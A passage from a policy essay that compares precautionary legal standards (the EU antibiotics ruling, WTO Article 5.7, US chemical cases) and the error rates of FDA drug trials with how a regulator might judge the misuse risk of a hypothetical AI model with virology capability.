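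Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance, now the EU's General Court, to suspend the ban while the case was pending. The court's president refused in 1999, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health. The court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that governments may act before the evidence is conclusive or the harm occurs, but not on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Governments must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from independent experts whose work is open to inspection.

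Segnana explains that the court left scientists to assess the risk and elected authorities to decide how much risk society should accept. An authority may therefore depart from its committee's advice, but it has to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. In this case, the judges gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is almost irreversible. They also thought it legitimate to protect drugs that were still rarely used, because doctors might need them later.

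The court was even more lenient about the evidence for banning a second drug, bacitracin zinc, on which nobody had consulted the committee. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), governments knew enough about similar antibiotics to exclude every drug used in both animals and people. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to cover all models above some level of biological capability without testing each one separately. That would help when tests lag behind new models, as long as the models are alike in the respect that matters.

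### Acting provisionally

The regulation described the antibiotics ban as an interim measure that could be reconsidered after further research, but the EU extended it to all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. World trade law is stricter about treating such measures as provisional.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from disease, pests and contaminated food. Governments normally have to base these rules on a risk assessment, but when there is too little scientific evidence for one, Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally on the information available. They must then look for the missing evidence and review the rules within a reasonable time.

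Japan lost a case in 1999 for neglecting these duties. It had required exporters to test pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit, in case a treatment that worked on one kind of apple failed on another, but it had neither sought the evidence that would have settled the matter nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. What counts as a reasonable time depends on how hard the evidence is to obtain. In this case it would have been fairly easy, so almost four years was too long. Japan lost again in 2003, over restrictions on American apples meant to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease that scientists had studied for generations. The WTO's appeal judges held that Article 5.7 applies when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, not whenever some uncertainty remains.

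For the virology model, a provisional rule might require safeguards now, commission a larger uplift trial, and schedule a review for soon after the results. This would satisfy the Rio rule without making the developer prove the impossible. Under Article 5.7, the government is expected to find the missing evidence, but the developer may be the only one with full access to the model, so the rule would have to oblige the developer to cooperate with the trial. A bigger problem is that the trial may also be inconclusive. Article 5.7 has no fixed end date, so a government that keeps looking and keeps finding too little evidence could apparently renew its measure for years.

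### A danger with no victims

Suppose the regulator has worrying results from red-team exercises, an uplift trial in which people with the model did slightly better than chance can rule out, and no attacks. Wait-and-see is one option, but the regulator wants to require filters and the vetting of users. Which test a court would apply depends on the wording of the AI statute in question. If judges borrowed the standards above, the outcomes might look like this:

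| Standard | Likely result for the virology model |
|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (1976) | The safeguards stand, and so would a decision not to require them |
| Benzene (1980) | Uncertain, because it depends on what counts as the "risk" |
| Asbestos (1991) | Filters and vetting may stand, but a ban fails unless the regulator has first shown that they are not enough |
| Antibiotics (2002) | The safeguards stand if independent experts have assessed the tests, and fail if they rest on an imagined scenario |
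| Article 5.7 | The safeguards stand for now, while the regulator seeks better evidence |

None of these standards requires a victim.

The benzene standard requires a significant risk to be more likely than not, but it is unclear how this applies when a regulator is unsure whether a model is dangerous. This ambiguity mattered little for chemicals. In the earlier example, the regulator was 10% sure that the model was dangerous, which added 0.1% a year to the probability of an attack with a million deaths. A developer would say that the model is probably harmless, so a significant risk is *not* more likely than not. The regulator would answer that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is itself a significant risk, and that it already exists given current knowledge. The regulator has the better argument, since a risk is a probability of harm, not an established harm. But a judge could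 easily side with the developer, so a statute should define "significant risk".

Stevens also gave his odds for one exposed person, which suits a workplace better than an epidemic. The extra 0.1% chance of a million deaths, spread across eight billion people, adds about a one in eight million chance of dying for each person. A court that looked at individual odds could dismiss almost any catastrophe as insignificant.

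The more basic problem is that all these cases concern exposures. Lead, benzene and asbestos had already poisoned people at some dose, and doctors had already seen resistant bacteria. The open questions were about smaller doses or how the harm spread. A misuse regulator has no comparable harm to extrapolate from and has to infer what people would choose to do with a model's help.

Remedies also work less well against an adversary. If a factory cuts benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1, its workers breathe about a tenth as much, but an attacker stopped by one model's filter may turn to another model. Smith's point about substitutes is therefore stronger here, and a developer could fairly raise it. The regulator would need evidence that rival models, including those anyone can download, give less help or have safeguards of their own.

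Stevens suggested that an agency could set a moderate limit, use medical tests as a backstop, and tighten the limit if workers' blood showed early damage. For an engineered epidemic, the nearest equivalent to those tests is a system for reporting precursor events.

The U.S. Supreme Court has asked for less evidence when the danger comes from an adversary. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach two groups on the government's terrorism list how to pursue their aims by peaceful, legal means. The court upheld a law that made this a crime. The majority thought that a government trying to prevent attacks need not prove every link in its reasoning before judges give weight to its predictions. Three justices dissented, objecting that the government had offered no real evidence that such teaching would help terrorists.

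That much deference would make it easy to regulate misuse, even badly. Judges could not always rely on public criticism to expose mistakes, because publishing the evidence might help an attacker. Smith faulted EPA for waiting until the hearings had closed to reveal a method that accounted for up to 80% of the estimated benefit for some products. A misuse regulator may have good reason never to make certain test results public. It could show them to independent experts with security clearance, including some chosen by the developer, and publish the experts' conclusions and disagreements without the dangerous details.

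## Which errors drug approval guards against

In most of those cases, governments were restricting products that people already used. By contrast, a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and is acceptably safe. Drug approval is therefore a long-running example of the strongest precautionary rule. It is also unusual because the people who run the tests decide in advance what error rate they will accept.

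### The law that followed thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. The law made this difficult, because an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time.

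Congress reversed that default in 1962 by requiring the FDA to approve each new drug before anyone could sell it. The maker also had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug was effective, even though the concern about thalidomide had been its safety. A regulator has to know a drug's benefit before deciding whether its risk is acceptable, because a useless drug can't justify any danger.

The FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring at least two successful trials, according to *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen's Worst Pills, Best Pills. The trials had to be randomised, so that chance decided who got the drug, and double-blind, so that neither patients nor researchers knew who got it. In 1997 Congress also allowed the FDA to accept one such trial with confirmatory evidence.

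### What a trial lets through

In a simple trial, half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment, and researchers compare the average results. Some difference will appear by chance even if the drug does nothing, so researchers set a significance level in advance. By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of clearing this bar. (People often quote the figure as 5%, which includes the equal chance that a useless drug will look harmful.)

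A trial of a drug that works can also fail by chance. Power is the probability that a trial detects a benefit of a stated size if it exists. Companies usually recruit enough patients for a power of 80% or 90%, so they know in advance that 10% to 20% of trials of drugs that work this well will fail.

Changing the approval threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both takes a better or larger trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, consider a drug whose benefit is only an eighth of the standard deviation between patients. A trial with 1,150 patients in each group has an 85% chance of detecting that benefit (its power), and raising the chance to 95% takes 1,664 in each group. Each extra patient delays the result, and half of the extra patients take a drug that may have side effects and no benefit. Montazerhodjat and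 Lo call the conventional error rates arbitrary and trace them to manufacturing, where throwing away a good product does far less damage than rejecting a good drug does in medicine.

### A thousand candidates

Suppose that companies test 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work and 900 are useless. If each drug gets one trial with 90% power, 90 of the working drugs pass and 10 fail. About 22 of the useless ones (2.5%) also pass. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a working drug has an 81% chance of passing both (0.9 × 0.9), and a useless one has a 0.06% chance (0.025 × 0.025).

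| Trials required | Working drugs approved | Working drugs missed | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 90% power | 90 | 10 | About 22 |
| Two, at 90% power | 81 | 19 | Fewer than 1 |
| One, at 80% power | 80 | 20 | About 22 |
| Two, at 80% power | 64 | 36 | Fewer than 1 |

The useless candidates outnumber the working ones nine to one, so with one trial at 90% power, a fifth of the approved drugs are useless, even though each useless candidate had only a 2.5% chance of approval.

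The second trial keeps out 22 useless drugs but also nine that work. If a working drug does more than about two and a half times as much good as a useless one does harm, the second trial does net harm, even before counting the money and time it takes. The result also depends on how many of the candidates work. If 500 of the 1,000 did, the second trial would keep out only about 12 useless drugs but 45 working ones.

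### The error nobody sees

When the FDA approves a bad drug, there are injured patients, lawsuits and newspaper stories. Doctors don't prescribe a working drug that fails its trial, so nobody learns that it worked, and the deaths it would have prevented look like ordinary deaths from the disease. In the example, nobody can tell the 10 missed drugs from the 878 useless ones that also failed.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA is too strict partly because it gives too much weight to errors of commission, such as approving a drug that kills, and too little to errors of omission, such as withholding one that would have saved lives. Someone who considers a death caused by a drug 1.5 times as bad as a death from disease would only just accept a drug with a 15% chance of saving him and a 10% chance of killing him. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would count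 the two deaths equally and maximise the chance of survival. In their simplified picture, the FDA instead sets separate limits for risk and benefit, so it can reject a drug as too risky even if the drug would save more people than it killed.

One example comes from Zeckhauser's own family. In the 1990s his wife had advanced breast cancer, and her doctors were reluctant to offer a bone marrow transplant because the procedure killed 4% of patients. When the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. But randomised trials later found that transplants improved survival little or not at all compared with ordinary chemotherapy, so the reasoning was sound but relied on a guess that was probably wrong. Regulators require trials mainly to prevent such mistakes.

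Viscusi and Zeckhauser's evidence about officials' motives is suggestive. More than 30 years before their paper, they ran a training course for FDA staff and asked why the participants didn't want to rely on subjective estimates of uncertain risks. Most answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. In a separate survey, 91 state judges imagined running a drug company and chose between two equally effective drugs. The first drug killed 1 patient in 100,000. The second killed an estimated 1 in 150,000, but scientists disagreed about that risk. Of the judges, 57% chose the first drug, whose risk was higher but better known. Neither finding measures how the FDA decides, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that the agency's bias towards worst cases is not well documented.

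People do sometimes notice errors of omission. At least 29 other countries had approved the cancer drug oxaliplatin before the United States did in 2002, so American patients could see what they were missing. AIDS patients also knew which experimental drugs they wanted. In October 1988 activists held a protest called "Seize Control of the FDA", and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs.

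Viscusi and Zeckhauser also argue that if the FDA rarely has to withdraw a drug, it must be too strict, much as an engineer whose bridges never fall may be building them too strong. Landes and Auker-Howlett (2024), in *Current philosophical perspectives on drug approval in the real world*, think regulators are too lenient. Companies or regulators withdrew fewer than 2% of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011, but this may only show that regulators prefer to change the label. Of 222 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, three left the market while 43 acquired new warnings about serious dangers. Landes and Auker-Howlett also cite a German review of 216 new drugs, which found no proven advantage over standard care for 58% of them.

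A new drug with "no proven advantage" may still work as well as the old one, so the German figure is better evidence that approval trials are easy to pass than that they let through drugs with no effect. Both complaints could be right, because an agency can approve many weak drugs and also reject some good ones. Lowering the standard for approval would help only with the second problem.

### One pivotal trial as the default

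In February 2026 the FDA announced that it would normally require one pivotal trial, the kind an approval mainly rests on, and confirmatory evidence. Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, explained the change in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Confirmatory evidence could come from animal models, related diseases or drugs, or research on how the drug works.

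*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) accepts that requiring a second trial cuts an inert drug's chance of success from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But it argues that this protection matters most when companies test substances with little reason to expect them to work, and that drug developers now know much more about biology. It adds that a pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, and that two badly designed trials can both give the wrong answer, for example if they compare the new drug with a treatment doctors no longer use.

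In the earlier example, their claim means that far more than 100 of the 1,000 candidates work. If close to 500 do, they have a good case, because the second trial rejects almost four working drugs for each useless one it stops. But they gave no estimate of the number, and the case for one trial depends heavily on it.

The FDA's shift to a single pivotal trial for most drugs was a smaller change than it sounded. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that one had been the most common number of studies per approval since 2017. The agency already approved drugs for cancer and rare diseases on a single trial, according to an expert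 quoted by BioPharm International (2026), so the new default mainly affects drugs for more common conditions.

Many of the critics objected to how the agency made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, told Al-Faruque that a two-page opinion piece was no substitute for a detailed explanation, and asked whether anyone else had been consulted. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's work on cancer drugs for years, said the policy and how it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Public Citizen wondered in its newsletter whether the policy would outlast the two officials. Both have since left those posts (Clinical Supply Leader, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, December 2026). The agency followed up in June with *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), but that guidance is a draft marked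 "not for implementation".

One trial can be as strict as two if it is large and has to meet a higher statistical threshold. If a company combined the patients from two trials at 90% power into a single trial, and the FDA raised the threshold until a useless drug again had only a 6-in-10,000 chance of passing, the power would be about 91%. This means 91 of the 100 working drugs would pass, instead of 81 with two trials. Califf said the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the two-trial criteria in this way. Since 2001, European regulators have accepted a single trial if its result is "exceptionally compelling" and much stronger than the usual threshold requires.

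Prasad and Makary did not propose a higher bar, so the confirmatory evidence has to stop the 22 useless drugs that pass the usual one. If it stopped half of them and no working drugs, about one approved drug in nine would still be useless. A second trial also protects against mistakes that aren't due to chance, such as spoiled supplies or badly kept records. If such a failure has a 4% chance of ruining any one trial, as in an example from Clinical Supply Leader, the chance of it ruining both of two independent trials is 0.16%.

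Counting trials may be the wrong approach altogether. In *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, Krebs, Bubela and McPhail (2025) propose calling evidence substantial once delaying a drug for more research would do more harm than the research is expected to do good. In one of their hypothetical cases, a new treatment seems to cure 65% of patients and the old one 55%, and a cure adds ten years of life. Another trial would take two years. During that time 900 patients would receive the old treatment and lose an average of one year each, so the trial is worthwhile only if its results would save later patients more than 900 years. The same test applied to delaying the virology model, and a regulator could use it for a safeguard as easily as for a drug.

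### Matching the bar to the disease

A regulator who requires only one trial still has to decide how strong the evidence from it must be. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated which threshold would do the least harm for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. They measured harm on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, their estimate of the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting a working drug at the severity of the disease, after allowing for existing treatments. The calculation also includes the harm to patients during the trial and the harm from the delay before other patients can get the drug.

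| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a working drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the regulator should accept a much higher rate of false positives about a drug's benefit. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the optimal rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

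By these figures, the conventional 2.5% limit on a useless drug's chance of approval is too strict for the deadliest diseases, but the FDA was already approving many of those drugs on one trial. The new one-trial default loosens the rule mostly for more common conditions, and for some of these, such as diabetes, 2.5% is already too loose. But requiring two trials cuts the chance to 0.06%, which is much stricter than the calculation recommends for any of the 25 diseases. The best rule for diabetes would be somewhere between one conventional trial and two.

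The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern because Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of all candidates work. If only 100 of 1,000 did, a 27.9% threshold would approve about 99 working drugs for pancreatic cancer along with 251 useless ones. With that mix of candidates and the same trial size, their formula would give a threshold between 8% and 9%, still more than three times the conventional figure.

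A lower bar would also change which drugs companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every one that reaches a final-stage trial. Suppose such a trial costs $100 million and approval is worth $1 billion. A company could then expect to profit from testing a drug it knew was useless if the chance of approval were above 10%. The paper recommends keeping that chance to roughly a quarter of the break-even figure, which is 2.5% here but would be much lower for a drug with a huge market. This is a serious objection to using 27.9% for everyone who claims to have a cancer drug, though it has less force if companies must first show good evidence from smaller trials.

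*Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) reviews methods for balancing the two types of error. It notes that the ideas are more than 60 years old but that drug developers hardly used them until recently. The methods require someone to decide how bad each error is, and patients with a fatal disease may accept risks that a regulator or a healthy taxpayer would not. But using the conventional bar also involves a judgement about how bad each error is, and that judgement is the same for pancreatic cancer and diabetes.

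### When the effect is a danger

An uplift trial of the virology model would use the same statistics as a drug trial, but the effect it measures is a danger instead of a benefit, so 90% power means that one dangerous model in ten goes undetected.

In the earlier example, the model was 10% likely to be dangerous. Missing the danger led to a net 4,500 expected deaths a year, and an unnecessary safeguard led to 500. Without a trial, the expected loss from error is 450 deaths a year whether or not the regulator requires the safeguard. One conventional trial reduces that to 56. What a second trial adds depends on how the regulator uses it:

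| The regulator requires the safeguard if | Chance of missing a danger | Chance of a false alarm | Expected deaths a year from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial finds a danger | 10% | 2.5% | 56 |
| Both of two trials find a danger | 19% | 0.06% | 86 |
| Either of two trials finds a danger | 1% | 4.9% | 27 |

The equivalent of the FDA's old rule is to act if either trial finds a danger, because the product then has to pass both trials before it can be sold without restrictions. Someone trained on drug trials might instead require both trials to find a danger, which looks like the old rule but would be worse than running only one trial. This assumes that the two trials make independent mistakes. If both use the same unrealistic task, the second will probably miss any danger that the first misses. Even with a single trial, the regulator should lower the threshold for acting until a missed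 danger and a false alarm each have about a 5% chance, which reduces the expected loss to 47 deaths a year.

Medicine can tolerate missing 10% to 20% of working drugs because a failed trial leaves patients with the treatments they already had. Those treatments are poor for someone with pancreatic cancer, but missing a new drug doesn't make anyone's prospects worse than before. When a test misses a danger in a model, the model goes on sale and people's prospects do get worse, so the conventional error rates don't carry over to misuse. Regulators can still use the same burden of proof, since under the 1962 law an inconclusive trial keeps the product off the market.

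A misuse regulator also can't rely as much as a drug regulator on correcting mistakes later. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA should prefer an uncertain drug to a well-understood one with the same expected risk, because doctors can learn from using it. For example, one treatment might be known to work half the time, while a new one's success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A patient who needs treatment twice can try the new one first and switch if it fails, for an average of 1.085 successes instead of 1. But nobody can withdraw an AI model once it has been released for anyone to download, and the first clear failure might be an epidemic.

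A lenient drug regulator will usually hear about injured patients within a few years, but a lenient misuse regulator might hear nothing for decades because attacks are so rare. The damage from being too strict, such as a vaccine that nobody developed, would be as hard to see as the harm from keeping a useful drug off the market. A misuse regulator may therefore get little feedback about either error, so it is more important to set the error rates deliberately before a trial begins. It also needs to treat a clean result with care, because failing to find a danger is weaker evidence of safety than showing that any danger is smaller than a stated margin, as the FDA requires for some side effects.

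## How medicine limits harms it cannot fully measure

Drug companies design most trials to detect a benefit, so the trials may be too small or too short to reveal a side effect. Side effects are therefore a closer analogy to misuse than benefits are, because they are harms that the usual trial may miss.

### When a trial finds no difference

A trial that finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments does not show that they are equally good, although people often call such a trial "negative" as if it did. Altman and Bland (1995) explained this mistake in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers reported that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100, which gave them only a 5% chance of a significant result even if one treatment was better by the amount they cared about.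 They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Trials too small to reliably detect a treatment's benefit were common. Of 71 "negative" trials published in a leading journal in 1978 and 1979, only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

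Small trials miss dangers for the same reason those trials missed benefits. If regulators accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety, a company could get almost any product approved by testing it on very few people.

In 1995, Altman and Bland thought it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is evidence for it, but they doubted that a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. The suspected dangers they mentioned included the spread of "mad cow disease" to people and a chemical in cot mattresses that some blamed for infant deaths. At the time, someone could have said of either that there was no clear evidence. Seven months later, the British government announced that the cattle disease had probably infected people, and the resulting illness has killed more than 170 people in Britain. An expert inquiry found no support for the mattress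 theory.

A more useful question is how large a danger the data cannot rule out. Researchers answer it with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with their data.

### Reversing the test

Before a non-inferiority trial starts, researchers set a ruling-out margin, the largest harmful effect they would tolerate. The product passes only if the whole confidence interval for the product's harmful effect lies below the margin.

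Suppose the margin for heart attacks is a relative risk of 1.3, meaning 30% more heart attacks than in the control group. A small trial finds no difference (a relative risk of 1.0), with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.7. The drug fails because the data can't exclude a 70% increase. A large trial of another drug finds a relative risk of 1.1, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.19. That drug passes, even though it probably causes a few heart attacks.

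A non-inferiority trial also reverses which error has the stricter limit. An ordinary trial for danger conventionally limits the chance of a false alarm to 2.5%, while its chance of missing a real danger is often 10% or 20%. In a non-inferiority trial, a drug whose added risk equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the trial is too small, the likely error is that a harmless drug fails, so the company has a reason to run a larger one.

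How big it must be depends mainly on the number of heart attacks or other events that occur, because patients who stay well add little information. With two equal groups, a harmless drug has a 90% chance of passing if the total number of events is about (6.48 / ln M)², where M is the margin and ln is the natural logarithm. If 2% of untreated patients have an event each year, the requirements are:

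| Margin | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Extra events a year per million users, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 6,100 | 16,000 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 12,800 | 10,000 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| 1.1 | 4,600 | 230,000 | 2,000 |

(A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.)

Unless a drug lowers the risk, even a huge trial can't be expected to exclude a margin of 1.0, so someone has to choose how much possible harm to accept. The last column shows that even a margin that sounds strict can allow a great deal of harm if many people take the drug.

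### Diabetes drugs after rosiglitazone

Before 2008 the FDA approved drugs for type 2 diabetes largely because they lowered blood sugar. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) reports that the trials typically lasted six months and often excluded patients who already had cardiovascular disease, the main cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes.

In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled the results of dozens of trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and found 43% more heart attacks among patients who took it. *Narrative review of data supporting alternate first-line therapies over metformin* reports a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98, so the true increase could have been trivial or close to a doubling. Congress investigated, and in July 2008 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 2 for requiring a long-term cardiovascular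 safety trial, or equivalent evidence, for every new diabetes drug.

Under the FDA's new guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a company had to show before approval that the upper end of the confidence interval for a drug's relative cardiovascular risk was below 1.8. If it was still above 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The estimate itself also had to be reassuring, and the FDA gave 1.5 as an example of one that would not be. Companies were to recruit older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks and strokes, and to have independent specialists classify each event without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

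The two margins were a compromise between speed and safety. A drug that really raised cardiovascular risk by 30% would have about a 44% chance of meeting the 1.8 margin in a trial with 122 events. It would have only a 2.5% chance of meeting the 1.3 margin later, but by then patients might have been taking it for years.

### What the trials found and what they cost

The new trials produced far more evidence. The diabetes drug saxagliptin had 40 cardiovascular events in its original trials and 1,222 in the later one, according to an FDA background paper (2018). If 40 events were split evenly between two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would run from 0.54 to 1.86, which is too wide to exclude a relative risk of 1.8. With 1,222 events, it would run from 0.89 to 1.12.

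By October 2018 companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. None raised the risk of the main cardiovascular events, and some lowered it. Empagliflozin reduced these events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%, and liraglutide reduced the events by 13%. The trials also revealed harms that companies had not been required to look for. More patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, and more patients on canagliflozin had amputations.

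In *Cardiovascular outcome trials of diabetes drugs*, Taylor and Leslie valued this information but criticised how researchers had obtained it. In most of the trials they reviewed, patients in the control group had higher blood sugar than those on the new drug, so part of any benefit may have come from better blood sugar control rather than from another effect of the drug. Many control patients also spent years with blood sugar above a level that one of the FDA's advisers had called ethically unacceptable.

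One trial of more than 14,000 diabetic patients cost nearly $250 million, according to *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure*. The first six trials to report results enrolled almost 50,000 volunteers. Regier and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who disagreed about whether the trials were worthwhile. Silvio Inzucchi of Yale called such trials an "enormous waste of time, money, and effort" when nobody suspected the drug of causing harm. He softened his view after helping to run the empagliflozin trial, which might not have happened without the guidance. Nissen, who had proposed the two-step process, said in AJMC's *Narrow vote calls for keeping drug safety trials but many see changes* that he had always expected the trials to reveal things nobody would otherwise have learned.

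Meanwhile, the case against rosiglitazone had weakened. The FDA relaxed its restrictions on the drug in 2013, after independent researchers re-examined a large trial. The original alarm was probably a false positive, at least for a risk as large as first reported. The policy it inspired still led to the discovery of real benefits and harms.

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether companies should have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even if it had shown no sign of danger. They voted 10 to 9 in favour. The FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record that many members would have preferred a single risk margin before approval, such as 1.5.

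The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), its draft replacement, has no fixed margin. A company should have at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug, including 1,500 patients who took it for a year and 500 who took it for two. At least 600 of the patients should have cardiovascular disease. If there is a specific concern, a company may still have to rule out a particular level of risk. The FDA made the change mainly because no trial had found an increased risk of heart attacks or strokes and because its advisers wanted the need for later trials to depend on signs of danger.

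The eight clean results are weaker evidence than they seem, because by the logic of the rule of three they are compatible with up to 31% of such drugs being harmful, and the eight drugs came from only three families. Companies may also have abandoned doubtful drugs because they knew a big trial was coming. But the FDA did not return fully to the old system. If 2% of patients a year had an event and the control group was as large as the treated group, a trial with 4,000 patient-years on the drug would record about 160 events across both groups. That is usually enough to exclude a risk ratio of 1.8 but not 1.3. In effect, the agency kept roughly its first margin for all drugs and reserved the second for those that look suspicious. This seems a sensible way to save $250 million per drug.

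### Harms that appear after approval

Regulators approve drugs knowing that some harms are still hidden. For drugs taken long term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines from 1994 suggest testing on about 1,500 people, with at least 100 of them taking the drug for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in 500. If a side effect takes a year to develop, the true rate could be 3% even if none of 100 people who took the drug for a year has it.

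Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial programme with 1,500 patients has a 14% chance of including at least one case. If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them will die. Trials also provide little evidence about people they exclude, such as pregnant women, or about unusual combinations of drugs.

Regulators compensate by monitoring drugs after approval. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, researchers search insurance and hospital records, and the FDA can require further studies. This system worked for Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug that the FDA approved in November 2004. Within months, doctors found a few cases of a brain infection so rare that even two or three were alarming, and the makers suspended sales in February 2005. Sales resumed in 2006 under a programme that allowed only registered doctors, pharmacies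 and clinics to provide the drug and required them to check patients for signs of infection. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to require such programmes for other drugs.

In the Institute of Medicine's *Characterizing and Communicating Uncertainty in the Assessment of Benefits and Risks* (2014), the risk researcher Timothy McDaniels used the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri as a case study of good practice. He argued that the acceptable risk should depend on the alternatives rather than on one scientific threshold. Some patients had few good alternatives, so a risk of about one in 1,000 could be worth taking.

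The same system failed badly with Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The FDA approved it in 1999 after trials that gave it to about 5,000 patients and found no sign of extra heart attacks. In 2000 a trial with some 8,000 arthritis patients found at least four times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the other patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. The FDA did not add the finding to the label until 2002.

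Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial meant to show that the drug prevented growths in the colon linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Among roughly 2,600 patients, 46 of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of those on a placebo. About 20 million Americans had taken the drug, and researchers led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

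Doctors spotted the Tysabri infections quickly because almost nobody gets that disease otherwise. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had no particular reason to blame the drug. A randomised trial resolved the matter after five years of use by millions of people had failed to. A drug that nearly doubled cardiovascular risk would have had less than a 2.5% chance of meeting the FDA's 1.8 margin, if the trial had lasted long enough for the harm to develop.

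### Approving drugs that nobody can test on the sick

Sometimes the ideal trial would be unethical. Researchers can't infect volunteers with smallpox to find out whether a treatment works, and there are no naturally infected patients to study because vaccination had eradicated the disease by 1980. Anthrax and plague still occur, but the severe forms an attacker might cause are too rare for ordinary trials.

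In 2002 the FDA adopted the Animal Rule, which allows it to approve a drug based on animal studies if trials of its effectiveness in people would be unethical and studies of natural outbreaks are not feasible. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the disease or poison causes harm and how the drug prevents it. The drug must work in more than one species, unless one species is a particularly good model for people. The studies must measure something that matters to patients, usually survival. Researchers must also know enough about how the drug behaves in animals and in people to choose an effective human dose.

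The rule relaxes only the requirements for showing that a drug works. Companies still have to test its safety in human volunteers, which can be ethical because it doesn't require infecting them with smallpox. They must also study how well the drug works in people if an outbreak makes this possible.

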